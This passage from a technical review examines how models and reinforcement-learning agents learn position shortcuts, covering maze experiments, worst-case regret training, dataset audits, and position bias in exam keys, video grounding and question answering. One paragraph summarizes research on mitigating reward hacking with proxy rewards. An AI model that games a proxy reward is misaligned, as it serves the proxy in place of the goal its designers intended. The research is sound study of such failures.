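where $\delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity of the better policy and $\delta G$ is the regret it would save.

Switching away from a position rule saves regret of $\alpha L$. If the complexity gap stays the same, making moved cheese ten times rarer delays the switch by slightly more than a factor of ten, and at $\alpha=0$ the switch never comes. On this account, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in Theorem 1 shrinks as training goes on and is larger when the intended rule is much more complex than the shortcut, so it is not a fixed property of the training method. However, Elliott and colleagues derived the formula for an idealized learner and leave its exact relation to real training open. They reported runs with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.7, so the formula is untested for rare counterexamples, where it would matter most.

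### Training against the worst case

Regret-based training replaces the average with a worst case. It looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on whichever mixture of levels $\Lambda$ is worst for that policy:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This is like a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses the levels. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the opponent chooses only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a failure that used to affect 1% of the score now affects all of it.

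Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment. In their basic setting the agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture, including deployment. This bound does not depend on the share $\alpha$. With the numbers used earlier, the policy can lose at most 0.02, whereas ordinary training allows a loss of more than 0.45. The position rule has a worst-case regret above 0.5, so the criterion excludes it. They also prove a converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on every mixture must satisfy this worst-case criterion.

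The guarantee depends on whether the opponent can produce distinguishing levels, which is easy if a program generates the game but harder if the training data are scanned invoices. It also covers only levels the opponent could have chosen. If a simulator never puts objects on the left half of a table, the guarantee doesn't apply to objects there. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level, because the worst levels may then involve regret that no policy can avoid, and the agent has no incentive to reduce its regret below that amount on other levels.

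The reward must also be reliable in the levels that distinguish the position rule from the intended goal, so that reaching moved cheese earns the point. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, don't assume the reward is reliable. They treat it as an approximation and train the agent against the worst true reward that would still correlate with it in familiar situations. But the worst true reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations that a reference policy never visits, and their guarantee covers only policies that stay where the reference policy goes. If moved targets are unfamiliar, this method would probably teach an agent to avoid them. That is safer than following the old position, but it doesn't teach the agent the intended goal.

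### How close real methods come

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws fresh levels from a fixed mixture, with two methods that approximate the opponent. Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels, estimates the agent's regret on newly drawn levels, and trains the agent on those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels in its buffer and keeps the high-regret variants. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In the corner maze, for example, they could change the walls or the starting point, but not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore produce more of the rare counterexamples only by editing ones it had already found.

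With access to the exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. At $\alpha=0$, there were no distinguishing levels for it to multiply. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese, and ACCEL then prevented the failure even at $\alpha=0$. The designers of such a system would not need to know that the corner is the shortcut, but they would have to let the program move the cheese.

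The maps of success by cheese position show that agents found the cheese over a larger area when the opponent was stronger. Some adversarially trained agents still earned little at isolated positions. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 also applies at this smaller scale, since failing at one of the 122 mapped positions would lower the average return by less than 0.01.

An opponent that looks for low return instead of high regret can end up choosing mostly unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, around 80% of the levels in the opponent's buffer had walls that cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary corner levels. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. Every policy has a regret of 0 in an unsolvable level, so looking for high regret steers the opponent away from such levels.

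Exact regret is hard to compute because it requires the best possible score for each level. In Keys and Chests, the third game, a program had to compare 21,600 sequences of collecting keys and opening chests to find that score. A more practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the best return it has ever achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are rare in that game's distinguishing levels, so agents seldom achieved a high score by chance, and the estimate understated how much better they could have done.

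A very consistent position rule could escape detection for the same reason. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in some level, its best and current returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, even though its true regret may be close to 1. Mice in the corner maze probably came across moved cheese by accident often enough to avoid this problem.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimate that relies less on lucky runs. It uses the agent's own predictions of future reward, and scores a level highly if the agent reaches a promising state and then does worse than predicted. This improved the results of every method it was combined with. The estimate was designed to find difficult levels, but it could miss some that expose a position shortcut, because it screens out unsolvable levels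 by giving a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. That would include solvable levels that a position rule always fails.

### What the corner and the dish can show about position

Only the corner maze has a positional proxy. The dish appears in a different place in each level, so an agent has to recognize it to follow it. Ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels to overcome the corner proxy as to overcome the dish proxy, even though the agent's input made the dish especially prominent. This could be evidence that position rules are unusually hard to train away.

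Theorem 1 does not predict such a difference, because it contains no term for the kind of cue. The difference must come from the learner's inductive biases, the tolerance, or how much reward a wrong choice loses, and the two games differ in ways that could affect all three. Touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses the cheese, whereas a mouse that reaches an empty corner can keep moving and may still find the cheese within its 128 steps. Each distinguishing level may therefore do less to correct a corner-seeker than a dish-seeker.

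The agents also get different practice. In the dish maze, the cheese and the dish appear together all over the maze, so the mouse learns from the start to reach any square. In the corner maze, it practises going to only one place, so when the cheese moves, it has to learn new routes as well as a new target. This problem would be peculiar to position shortcuts, because an agent whose target always has the same colour can still practise going to different places. But it would be a gap in the agent's capabilities as much as a preference for the corner.

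The keys shortcut has nothing to do with position, yet it was about as hard to overcome as the corner, so a high threshold doesn't show that a cue is positional. A fairer comparison would end the episode when the mouse reaches the corner, as happens at the dish, and would first train both groups of mice to walk to arbitrary squares. If the corner still needed ten times as many counterexamples, there would be a much stronger case for treating position separately.

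## Dataset audits: how much can be scored from position alone

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could decide how often the cheese was placed outside the corner, but in an existing dataset, researchers have to count how often the target is somewhere unusual. They usually do this with a position-only baseline, a predictor that ignores the content and guesses from the usual distribution of target locations.

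To build one for a list, count how many training targets sit in each slot, find the commonest slot, and give that slot as the answer to every test item. If the slots have the same shares $p_i$ in training and test, the baseline scores

$$\text{accuracy}=\max_i p_i .$$

Suppose the right answer is A in 40% of questions and B, C and D in 20% each. Always choosing A then scores 40%, while random guessing scores 25%. If the testers shuffle the options, always choosing A scores 25% on average, whatever the training data looked like.

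In this example, 60% of the questions contradict the rule "always choose A". That is far more than the roughly 10% that got mice in the corner maze to go to the cheese, so a model trained on these questions is unlikely to answer A every time. But position can still help when a model has narrowed a question down to A and B and finds them equally plausible, because A is right in $0.4/(0.4+0.2)$, or two thirds, of such cases. A moderate skew should therefore mainly affect the questions that a model finds hard.

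### Exam keys written by people

*Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2001) found that people who write multiple-choice questions prefer to put the right answer in the middle rather than at the ends, by up to 3 or 4 to 1. At 4 to 1, a four-option test would have 40% of its right answers at B, 40% at C and 10% at each end, so always choosing B would score 40%. People who guess also prefer the middle. According to the journal version, *Guess where* (2003), about 55% of wrong answers in a typical four-option test are in the two central positions. As a result, questions with the right answer in the middle are easier and are worse at distinguishing strong students from weak ones.

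Testing companies usually even out the positions of right answers by hand, a practice known as key balancing. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) examined the answer keys of ten published SATs, the American college admission test. Right answers were spread more evenly across positions than chance would produce, and never appeared in the same position more than three times in a row. In the five-option questions, the right answer was in the same position as the previous one 16% of the time, instead of the 20% expected by chance.

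Always guessing the most common position would gain almost nothing on a balanced answer key, but position is still informative. A test taker can answer the questions they know, count how often they have used each letter, and give the least-used letter for all the rest. In simulations, test takers who knew 90% of the answers guessed right on 32% of the others, and this strategy added 10 to 16 points to a verbal score. An audit should therefore check the order of the correct answers as well as how often each position is correct. If the key is randomized, any guess based on position has exactly a $1/k$ chance of being right, where $k$ is the number of options. Israel's national testing institute switched to randomized keys in 1999 because of this work.

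### Questions written by language models

Developers and teachers also use language models to write test questions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions about school subjects and news articles, and had five models that accept images write questions about pictures. Llama models often put the right answer at A, Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models under-used D. Only the Gemini pattern looks much like the human preference for the middle.

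The share of right answers in first position ranged from 11.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 47.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Despite Gemini's low figure, always choosing the most common letter in its school-subject questions would score at least 42%. The shares of the four letters in those questions differed from 25% by a total of 69 percentage points, and half of this, 34.5 points, is excess above 25%. One letter can fall short by at most 25 points, so at least two must have fallen short, and at most two share the excess. At least one letter is therefore 17.25 points or more above 25%.

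When Tang and colleagues removed the letters and asked for four unlabelled options, nine of the ten language models put the right answer first more often. Asking the models to balance the positions spread the right answers more evenly, although smaller models still struggled. However, a model could even out the letters by avoiding repeats, which is also the weakness of hand-balanced keys and can't be detected from each position's share alone. Having a program shuffle the options afterwards avoids both problems. The newest model in the study was Gemini 3 Pro, so current models may place answers differently, but shuffling works regardless of how a model places them.

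### Finding a moment without watching the video

An early audit in video concerned models that find a described moment. Given a video and a sentence such as "person pouring coffee into a cup", the model has to return a start and end time. An answer usually counts as correct if its overlap with the official moment is large enough:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{time covered by both}}{\text{time covered by either}} .$$

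Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) examined the two standard datasets in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*. In Charades-STA, which consists of short videos of household activities, the moments tended to start at the very beginning and last about a fifth of the video. Their position was also related to the wording of the descriptions. Moments described with "open" were usually near the beginning, and those described with "leave" were often at the end.

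Three "blind" baselines never receive the video. The first draws its guess from the overall distribution of moments and is the only one that uses position alone. The second uses the distribution for the first verb in the sentence, and the third is a neural network that reads the whole sentence. Random times had an overlap above 0.5 for 10.77% of the sentences in Charades-STA and 13.57% in ActivityNet Captions, a dataset of YouTube videos. The verb baseline beat several trained video models on Charades-STA, and the sentence network came close to the best model on ActivityNet. The overall distribution was less useful on ActivityNet, so an audit of position alone can miss a shortcut that combines position with words.

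Human annotators did no better than the best models when scored against the official answers. On ActivityNet, a randomly chosen annotator scored 35.4% and a model called 2D-TAN scored 44.8%. The annotators watched the videos but did not know the patterns in the dataset's answers, and they often disagreed about where a moment began and ended. When a match with any of several new human annotations counted as correct, the annotators scored 72.4% and the model scored 60.24%.

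In *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2021) then redistributed both datasets so that position would stop helping. They pooled all the moments, estimated how common each one's location was, and set aside the 20% with the least common locations as a test set. They then moved some examples so that no video was in both training and test, and kept a second test set with the usual locations. The table gives the percentage of moments found with an overlap above 0.7, with a deduction for errors in the start and end times.

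| Method | Charades, usual places | Charades, unusual places | ActivityNet, usual places | ActivityNet, unusual places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only baseline | 9.34 | 2.21 | 12.27 | 0.11 |
| CTRL | 11.86 | 11.97 | 4.29 | 2.53 |
| 2D-TAN | 24.99 | 11.75 | 27.36 | 9.11 |
| SCDM | 30.79 | 22.22 | 22.04 | 9.31 |
| DRN | 26.74 | 15.91 | 25.71 | 14.33 |

The position-only baseline beat three of the eight trained models on ActivityNet when the answers were in their usual places. Its score collapsed, as intended, when the answers were in unusual places, and most trained models also lost a large part of their scores.

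Position does not explain all of these losses. CTRL is a useful control because it compares the sentence with each clip separately, ignoring where the clip sits in the video. It lost nothing on Charades but 41% of its score on ActivityNet. Yuan and colleagues had excluded moments longer than half the video from the ActivityNet test of unusually placed moments, which made it harder because long moments are easier to hit. DRN's loss of 44% there is hardly larger than CTRL's, so it is weak evidence of a position shortcut. 2D-TAN's result on Charades is better evidence, because it lost more than half its score even though the unusually placed moments in that dataset were longer and, if anything, easier to hit.

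Later methods narrowed the gap without closing it. In *A Closer Look at Debiased Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, Lan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) modified 2D-TAN to reduce the influence of location and other misleading cues. Their model scored 22.70% on Charades moments in unusual places, up from 13.73% for their run of the original but still below its own 34.71% on moments in usual places. *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) varied the locations of moments during training. This raised another model's score on Charades moments in unusual places from 46.73% to 54.89%, at the easier overlap threshold of 0.5.

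The original Charades-STA benchmark has also become a poor guide to current models, for reasons that may have little to do with position. *TimeLens* (2025) compared scores on it with scores on a re-annotated version. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 rose from 18.3% to 42.0%, while the much smaller VideoChat-Flash fell from 51.4% to 37.9%. VideoChat-Flash may have fallen because it had learned patterns in the old annotations, including where in a video the answers usually occur. But the re-annotation changed the official answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of position.

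### Looking at the centre of a photograph

Researchers who predict where people look in photographs met the same problem years earlier. Their saliency models score each point of an image by how likely people are to look at it. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) explains that people look at the centre a great deal, partly because photographers put interesting things there and partly because it is a good place from which to take in a scene. Predicting a blurry spot in the middle of every image is therefore a strong position-only baseline.

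A common measure of these models, the area under the curve (AUC), is roughly the probability that a model scores a point that people looked at higher than a random point in the same image, so chance is 0.50. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, found that a map containing only the centre spot scored 0.78, almost as high as the 0.80 scored by a map of one person's gaze when used to predict where others looked.

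The shuffled AUC replaces the random points with points that people looked at in other images. These are also mostly near the centre, so the spot gives them values about as high as those for points from the image being scored. The spot's score fell to 0.51, while one person's gaze still scored 0.64. The same idea would work for other tasks, by comparing each target's location with the locations of targets from other examples.

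The shuffled score has a drawback, which is that it penalizes models for predicting the centre even when people really look there. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) notes that it can reward models that favour the edges. An alternative is to measure how much a model adds to the baseline. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a location and $B(x)$ is the baseline's, the information gain over $N$ observed locations is

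$$\text{gain}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 P(x_i)-\log_2 B(x_i)\right].$$

The centre spot is the baseline, so it scores 0 by definition. A gain of 1 means the model typically gave the observed locations twice the baseline's probability. The measure doesn't penalise a model for using the centre, but a model that uses only the centre gains nothing. This suits gaze prediction, where the centre is part of the right answer, but in the coin game the designers didn't want the agent to use the end of the level at all.

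The strength of the centre bias also varies between datasets. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) found that performance dropped by around 40% when they applied models trained on one dataset to another. Training on more diverse datasets did not remove the gap. Adjusting fewer than 20 parameters for each dataset closed more than 75% of the gap, and much of that improvement needed only 50 examples. These parameters controlled the centre bias, the spread of people's gaze and the scale of relevant features.

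A similar audit of screenshots would calculate, for each point on the screen, the share of training targets whose clickable area contains it. The highest share is the score a model would get by always clicking that point. Since buttons are small, this score could be close to zero even if most targets were along the top edge. Information gain over a map of target locations would detect such a cluster. The map would also show regions without targets, which can become blind zones for a model trained on the data.

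### The same data, used differently

An audit measures whether a position shortcut was available, but models trained on the same data can differ in whether they use it. Otani and colleagues tested this by cutting the test videos into short segments and shuffling them. A model that uses a video's content to find the moment a sentence describes should give different answers and score much worse on the shuffled videos. On ActivityNet, 2D-TAN gave exactly the same answer for 67.9% of the sentences, and its score hardly changed on either dataset. SCDM also kept its score on ActivityNet, but lost much of it on Charades-STA. Both models could have learned where moments usually occur in Charades-STA, but only SCDM depended much on the video. Even SCDM seems to have relied partly on the dataset's patterns, because its predicted moments shifted in the shuffled videos but stayed about the same length.

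Where a model places its answers is also evidence that it uses position. *Towards Debiasing Temporal Sentence Grounding in Video* (2021) plotted a model's predictions for ActivityNet moments in unusual places. Even after two attempts to remove the bias, the predictions still resembled the distribution of the training moments, as one would expect if the model were choosing positions that were common in training.

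A model can also favour fixed positions for reasons unrelated to how often they appeared in training. WSSL, one of the models that Yuan and colleagues tested, was trained on videos and sentences without the times of the moments the sentences described. Its answers converged on the whole video, the first half or the second half. Since its training included no locations to copy, this looks more like a fixed preference than copying.

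## Training experiments where position competes with other cues

Auditing a dataset can't show which cue a model will use when several would work, so researchers build training sets in which position and other cues all lead to the right answer. They then test the trained models on examples where the cues disagree.

Ko and colleagues first studied position alone, using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which every answer is a stretch of the passage. About a third of the training questions (28,263 of 87,599) have their answer in the first sentence. The researchers trained three models on only these questions and tested them on ordinary ones. Two were BERT and XLNet, language models already trained on large amounts of text, and the third was BiDAF, an older, smaller network. The table gives F1 scores, which award partial credit when the predicted and correct answers share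 some words.

| Model | Random sample of the same size | Answers only in the first sentence | Answers only in the first sentence, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.52 | 27.92 | 62.84 |
| BERT | 85.06 | 37.48 | 81.64 |
| XLNet | 88.32 | 45.27 | 79.16 |

BERT's score of 37.48 averages 85.81 on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 12.12 on all others. Even in the first sentence, the model still had to pick the right words, so it had learned to match questions to text but mostly did so only there. When Ko and colleagues trained it on answers from another sentence, it did best on that sentence instead, so where it made errors depended on where the answers had been in training.

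Two changes to the training passages removed most of the problem. Shuffling the sentences, which spread the answers around, raised BERT's score to 81.90. Cutting everything after the first sentence raised it to 81.18, which is more surprising because the answers stayed in the same place. This probably worked because the cut passages had no later sentences, so training never penalized BERT for choosing words from them. If so, BERT learns the shortcut partly from seeing later sentences that never contain the answer.

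The repair in the last column leaves the passages alone and adds a position-only baseline to the model during training. If $p_i$ is the model's own probability that the answer starts at word $i$, training scores the combined probability

$$\hat p_i\;\propto\;p_i\,e^{\,g\,b_i},$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for the rest, and $g$ is the strength of the baseline. The baseline already favours the first sentence, so the model gains little by favouring it too and has to improve its choice of words. Ko and colleagues then remove the baseline for testing. With $g$ fixed at 1, the baseline multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only 2.7, and BERT reached just 42.24. When the training procedure could adjust $g$, its average was 7.42, which multiplies the odds by about 1,700, and BERT reached 81.64.

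Unlike the fixes in the game experiments, this one did not require moving the targets. Every training answer was still in the first sentence, so the position rule still fit all the training data. The researchers instead designed the training procedure to discount position, which a designer can do only after suspecting that the model relies on it.

### Three shortcuts that all work

Ko and colleagues showed that models will use position, but not that they prefer it to other shortcuts. For *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa selected training questions that each of three simple rules could solve. Under the position rule, the answer is in the first sentence. Under the word-matching rule, it is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. Under the type-matching rule, it is the only name in the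 passage of the kind the question asks for, such as a person or an organization.

They then built test sets in which only one rule worked. In the position-only set, for example, the answer was in the first sentence, but another sentence matched the question's wording better and the passage contained several names of the right kind. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but starts from different pretrained weights, on SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, a dataset of Google search queries. They repeated each training run with five random seeds.

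In all four combinations of model and dataset, the models scored highest on the position-only set throughout training, and this score rose steeply in the first few hundred steps. Scores on the other two single-rule sets were lower, but still higher than on questions that none of the rules could solve. The models had therefore learned a mixture of shortcuts and relied most on position.

All three cues worked for every training question, but they were not equally informative. Type matching gives the complete answer, while the position rule only narrows the search to one sentence, yet the model favored position. However, each test set contains different questions, so some of the gap between the scores could come from differences in difficulty. Scoring a normally trained model on the same sets would show how much.

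### Measuring how easy a shortcut is to learn

Shinoda and colleagues suspected that models prefer position because it is easy to learn, and they used description length to measure how easy it is. Description length is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the answers to a receiver who has only the questions and passages. If both use the same model to predict each answer, an answer with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit to send, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

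In practice, the researchers divide the data into portions. They train a fresh model on the portions sent so far, use it to predict the next portion, and add up the costs:

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{k-1}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $D_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ portions, $x$ is a question with its passage, $y$ is the answer, and $q_{k-1}$ is the probability given by the model trained on all earlier portions. Before any training, all answers get the same probability. The total stays low if the model predicts well after only a few examples. Shinoda and colleagues calculated this total for sets of equal size in which only one shortcut worked.

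| Dataset and model | Position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |

The figures are in kilobits. The NaturalQuestions sets had 4,000 examples each, so BERT needed about 1.6 bits per example when position worked and 3.1 when word matching worked. On SQuAD, the gap between BERT's figures for position and word matching is small enough that it could be due to variation between random seeds.

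RoBERTa on SQuAD is an exception, because word matching had a shorter description than position (3.73 against 4.22). Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa is better at learning to match words. But after training on SQuAD questions that all three rules could solve, RoBERTa still scored highest on the position-only set. Description length therefore predicted the wrong rule in one of four cases, and in another the two shortest descriptions were nearly equal in length.

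The measure also includes more than the cue itself. A model that has learned that the answer is in the first sentence still has to find it there, and the difficulty of finding it counts towards the total. These figures are therefore better read as the difficulty of a whole task in which a particular shortcut works.

Shinoda and colleagues also compared the loss landscapes around the shortcuts. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and the landscape is how it changes as the model's internal numbers change. The researchers trained each model on a set where only one shortcut worked, so that it relied mainly on that shortcut. They then measured its loss on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, before and after moving its internal numbers in two random directions.

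The position models tended to have a lower loss, and it stayed low over a wider area. If many nearby settings work almost as well, training is more likely to arrive at one of them. Elliott and colleagues' local learning coefficient, which helped explain why maze agents learned the corner first, rests on a similar idea. But the plots cover only two directions out of millions, and Shinoda and colleagues compared them by eye. The plots also don't show why the position rule has so many workable settings.

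### The meaning of the 70% figure

Shinoda and colleagues also trained BERT on sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions, varying the share whose answer was outside the first sentence of the passage. When this share reached 70%, BERT scored equally well on first-sentence answers and on all others.

The thresholds of 2% and 10% in the game experiments are the points where agents became much better at reaching moved targets, whereas 70% is the point where the scores on moved answers and first-sentence answers became equal. The score on moved answers could have recovered most of its loss long before that, so the 70% figure doesn't show that 70% of targets have to move before a model stops using position. Beyond 70%, the score on first-sentence answers fell, so the imbalance reversed.

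The figure is also close to the share of SQuAD training answers that are outside the first sentence, which is 68%. After training on the full dataset, Ko and colleagues' BERT scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the others. A balance point near 70% may therefore mean only that the first sentence had about as many answers as expected for one sentence among several.

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that easily learned shortcuts need a smaller share of counterexamples. They base this partly on the word-matching and type-matching shortcuts, for which the two scores stayed unequal at almost every share. But questions that share few words with the passage may be harder whether or not a model uses a shortcut, in which case no mixture of training data would make the scores equal. According to Shinoda and colleagues, Lovering and colleagues had earlier found that, in simple grammatical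 tasks, cues that are easier to extract need more counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues examined when errors on the counterexamples became rare, which is closer to the question in the games.

The second half of the study uses multiple-choice questions to compare two cues other than position: words that often appear in right options, and overlap in wording between an option and the passage. Models relied on overlap early in training and more on the telltale words by the end, so the first shortcut a model learns is not always the one it later relies on most. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that newer tests also have clues in their options. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, reached substantial accuracy on popular benchmarks after training on the options without the questions. Neither study shows whether a model would rely more on the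 position of option A or on a telltale word if both always indicated the right answer.

### Location against colour, size and shape

Image experiments make it easier to separate cues, but the best-known ones don't include location among the competing cues. Scimeca and colleagues used a collection of simple shapes that records each object's location, but they varied location at random. They estimated how complex each of the other cues was by finding the smallest network that could memorize the labels. That network had 1,200 adjustable numbers for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape, and more than 273,000 for orientation. This order largely matches the networks' preferences, and the same measurement could be made for location. Hermann and colleagues also placed their objects at random, and varied how easy each cue was to extract by changing the object's size.

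*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) did test location. Each picture contains one handwritten digit in one of nine places, and the digit's colour, lightness, size and texture also vary. In one type of training set, two properties always go together. For example, every 2 might be at the top left, every 3 in the centre and every 4 at the bottom right. The network is trained to identify one of the two properties, such as the digit's shape, and then tested on pictures where the two no longer always go together. Eulig and colleagues did this for all 30 combinations of a target property and a competing one.

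The table shows the percentage of test pictures on which a network called ResNet-50 recognized the target property, averaged over the five competitors. Guessing would score 33%. A score near zero means the network nearly always followed the other cue.

| Property to recognize | Trained from scratch | Only the last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 100 | 68 |
| Colour (hue) | 72 | 85 |
| Lightness | 58 | 72 |
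| Shape | 42 | 33 |
| Size | 32 | 28 |
| Texture | 3 | 10 |

When the network trained from scratch had to recognize position, no other cue interfered. Most of the networks in the study also used position as a shortcut when they had to recognize something else, although when the task was to recognize lightness, they seem to have learned a combination of lightness and position. These results are the clearest evidence that networks can favor position over other cues when all are equally reliable.

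The last column of the table shows how fragile that result is. For this test, Eulig and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and retrained only its last layer. In some of the trials where position competed with another cue, the network now used colour instead. Its existing features still contained enough information about location, because it recognized position 99% of the time when no other cue competed. Eulig and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet does little to encourage a network to represent location explicitly. They also warn that they chose the categories by intuition, including how far apart the places are and how different the colours are, so their ranking depends on the dataset and doesn't measure a cue's general strength.

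Two of their results bear on how to repair a position shortcut. When 5% of training pictures broke the connection between the two properties, the score for shape rose from 42% to 99% in the network trained from scratch. In another experiment, Eulig and colleagues let two of three categories share their values of the competing cue, while the third always had its own. In the digit example, the 3s and 4s would each appear in the same two places, but every 2 would stay at the top left. Recognition of the third category hardly improved for most properties. For an invoice program, this suggests that varying the location of the total might not stop the program from finding the date by its location.

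Whether a network can take a position shortcut also depends on its design. In the star-and-moon experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a fully connected network, in which each pixel has its own connections, scored 51.0% after the shapes moved, while a convolutional network trained on the same 4,000 pictures scored 100%. ResNet-50 is also convolutional, but it readily used position. The difference probably comes from depth. Each unit in the smaller network's last convolutional layer covers 29 by 29 pixels of a 200 by 200 picture, so most units cover no part of the picture's edge. Units in a deep network cover much larger areas, and the edges can provide reference points for position.

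Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, gave similar tasks to people. In one task, a figure's overall shape and a coloured patch at a particular location both identified its category. People relied on shape and mostly ignored cues such as the patch, even when these predicted the category better. Convolutional networks often relied on such local cues, even after training that had made them favour shape. The patch combines location with colour, so the experiment is not a pure test of position. But because people and networks relied on different cues, it shows that the statistics of the training data don't determine which cue is used.

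### A preference for position, or a convenient format

Hermann and colleagues' idea of availability, or how easily a network can extract a cue, is one way to interpret these results. In artificial data, they made a cue more available by strengthening its signal or reducing the processing steps needed to recover it. Because some reliance on a correlated cue is justified, they measured how much more a network relied on the cue than an ideal classifier would. Deeper networks showed more of this excess reliance, and networks without nonlinear processing showed little.

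Position is easy for the model to use in the question-answering experiments. BERT is explicitly given the position of each word, and it also outputs positions, since it has to mark where the answer starts and ends. Ko and colleagues think this output format is one cause of the bias. Word matching is harder because it requires comparing the question with every sentence. Networks would probably rely on position under these conditions even if they had no general preference for it.

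In an experiment that supports this explanation, Ko and colleagues made position harder to read without moving any answers. They replaced the usual position numbers with random ones that still increased from word to word. BERT's score on answers outside the first sentence rose from 12.12 to 34.63, and its score on first-sentence answers fell from 85.81 to 80.73. The shortcut weakened but did not disappear, perhaps because the order of the words still showed roughly where the first sentence was.

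ResNet-50 chose colour over position when the features from its earlier training made colour easier to use. Similarly, the maze agents' apparent preference for colour depended on how computers store yellow. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, reliance on the corner was harder to overcome than reliance on the dish, but those games differed in more than the type of cue. Overall, the evidence favours the prediction that a model will tend to choose position when the input or output format makes position easy to read, but it does not establish a preference for position across formats.

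Availability would be more useful if researchers could measure it before training a model, but current measures are imperfect. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises when a cue correlates more strongly with the right answer, so it does not fully separate ease of extraction from reliability. The measure can also miss shortcuts that the network learns later when a dataset contains several. An older explanation, from *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), is that networks settle on whichever cue takes fewer passes through the data to learn. The number of passes is easy to measure, but only by training a network on each cue.

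The experiments that directly compared position with other cues used models that are small by current standards, and more recent studies address the question only indirectly. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on data in which a misleading correlation held in 10% or 90% of cases. Performance often, but not always, got worse at 90%, and the best of three training methods depended on the task. They compared training methods and did not rank cues. Li and colleagues found that the order of answer options still affects current language models, but they tested finished models and did not control their training data.

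Earlier training probably matters a great deal in current models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after training to follow instructions, and found similar results through roughly the first half of their layers. This fits the view that further training mostly changes how much a model uses features it can already extract. If so, whether such a model relies on position over other cues would depend on which features its earlier training made easy to extract, as it did for ResNet-50.

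Most current language models write their answers as text instead of marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Ko and colleagues expected such models to show less position bias, but did not test any. Repeating Shinoda and colleagues' experiment with a model that writes its answers would show how much of position's advantage over other cues came from the output format.

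## Moving the right answer: tests on language models

Outsiders can move the right answer in a multiple-choice test and see whether GPT-5.2 still finds it, even though they cannot retrain the model with the answers in different places. In the basic version, testers put the right option at A in every question, then at B, C and D, and compare the four scores. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, did this with 899 questions from Chilean teachers' exams. They swapped the right option with whichever option was in the target slot, so the other two stayed where they were. Some models did worse when the right answer was at D.

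If a model went only by the content of the options, its scores would be about the same in all four rounds, wherever the right answers were placed. A model that always answered A would score 100% with the right answers at A and zero in the other three rounds, so a high score at one position doesn't prove that the model knows the answers. The average of the four scores, 25% in this case, is a fairer measure of what the model knows.

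### Eight models in five languages

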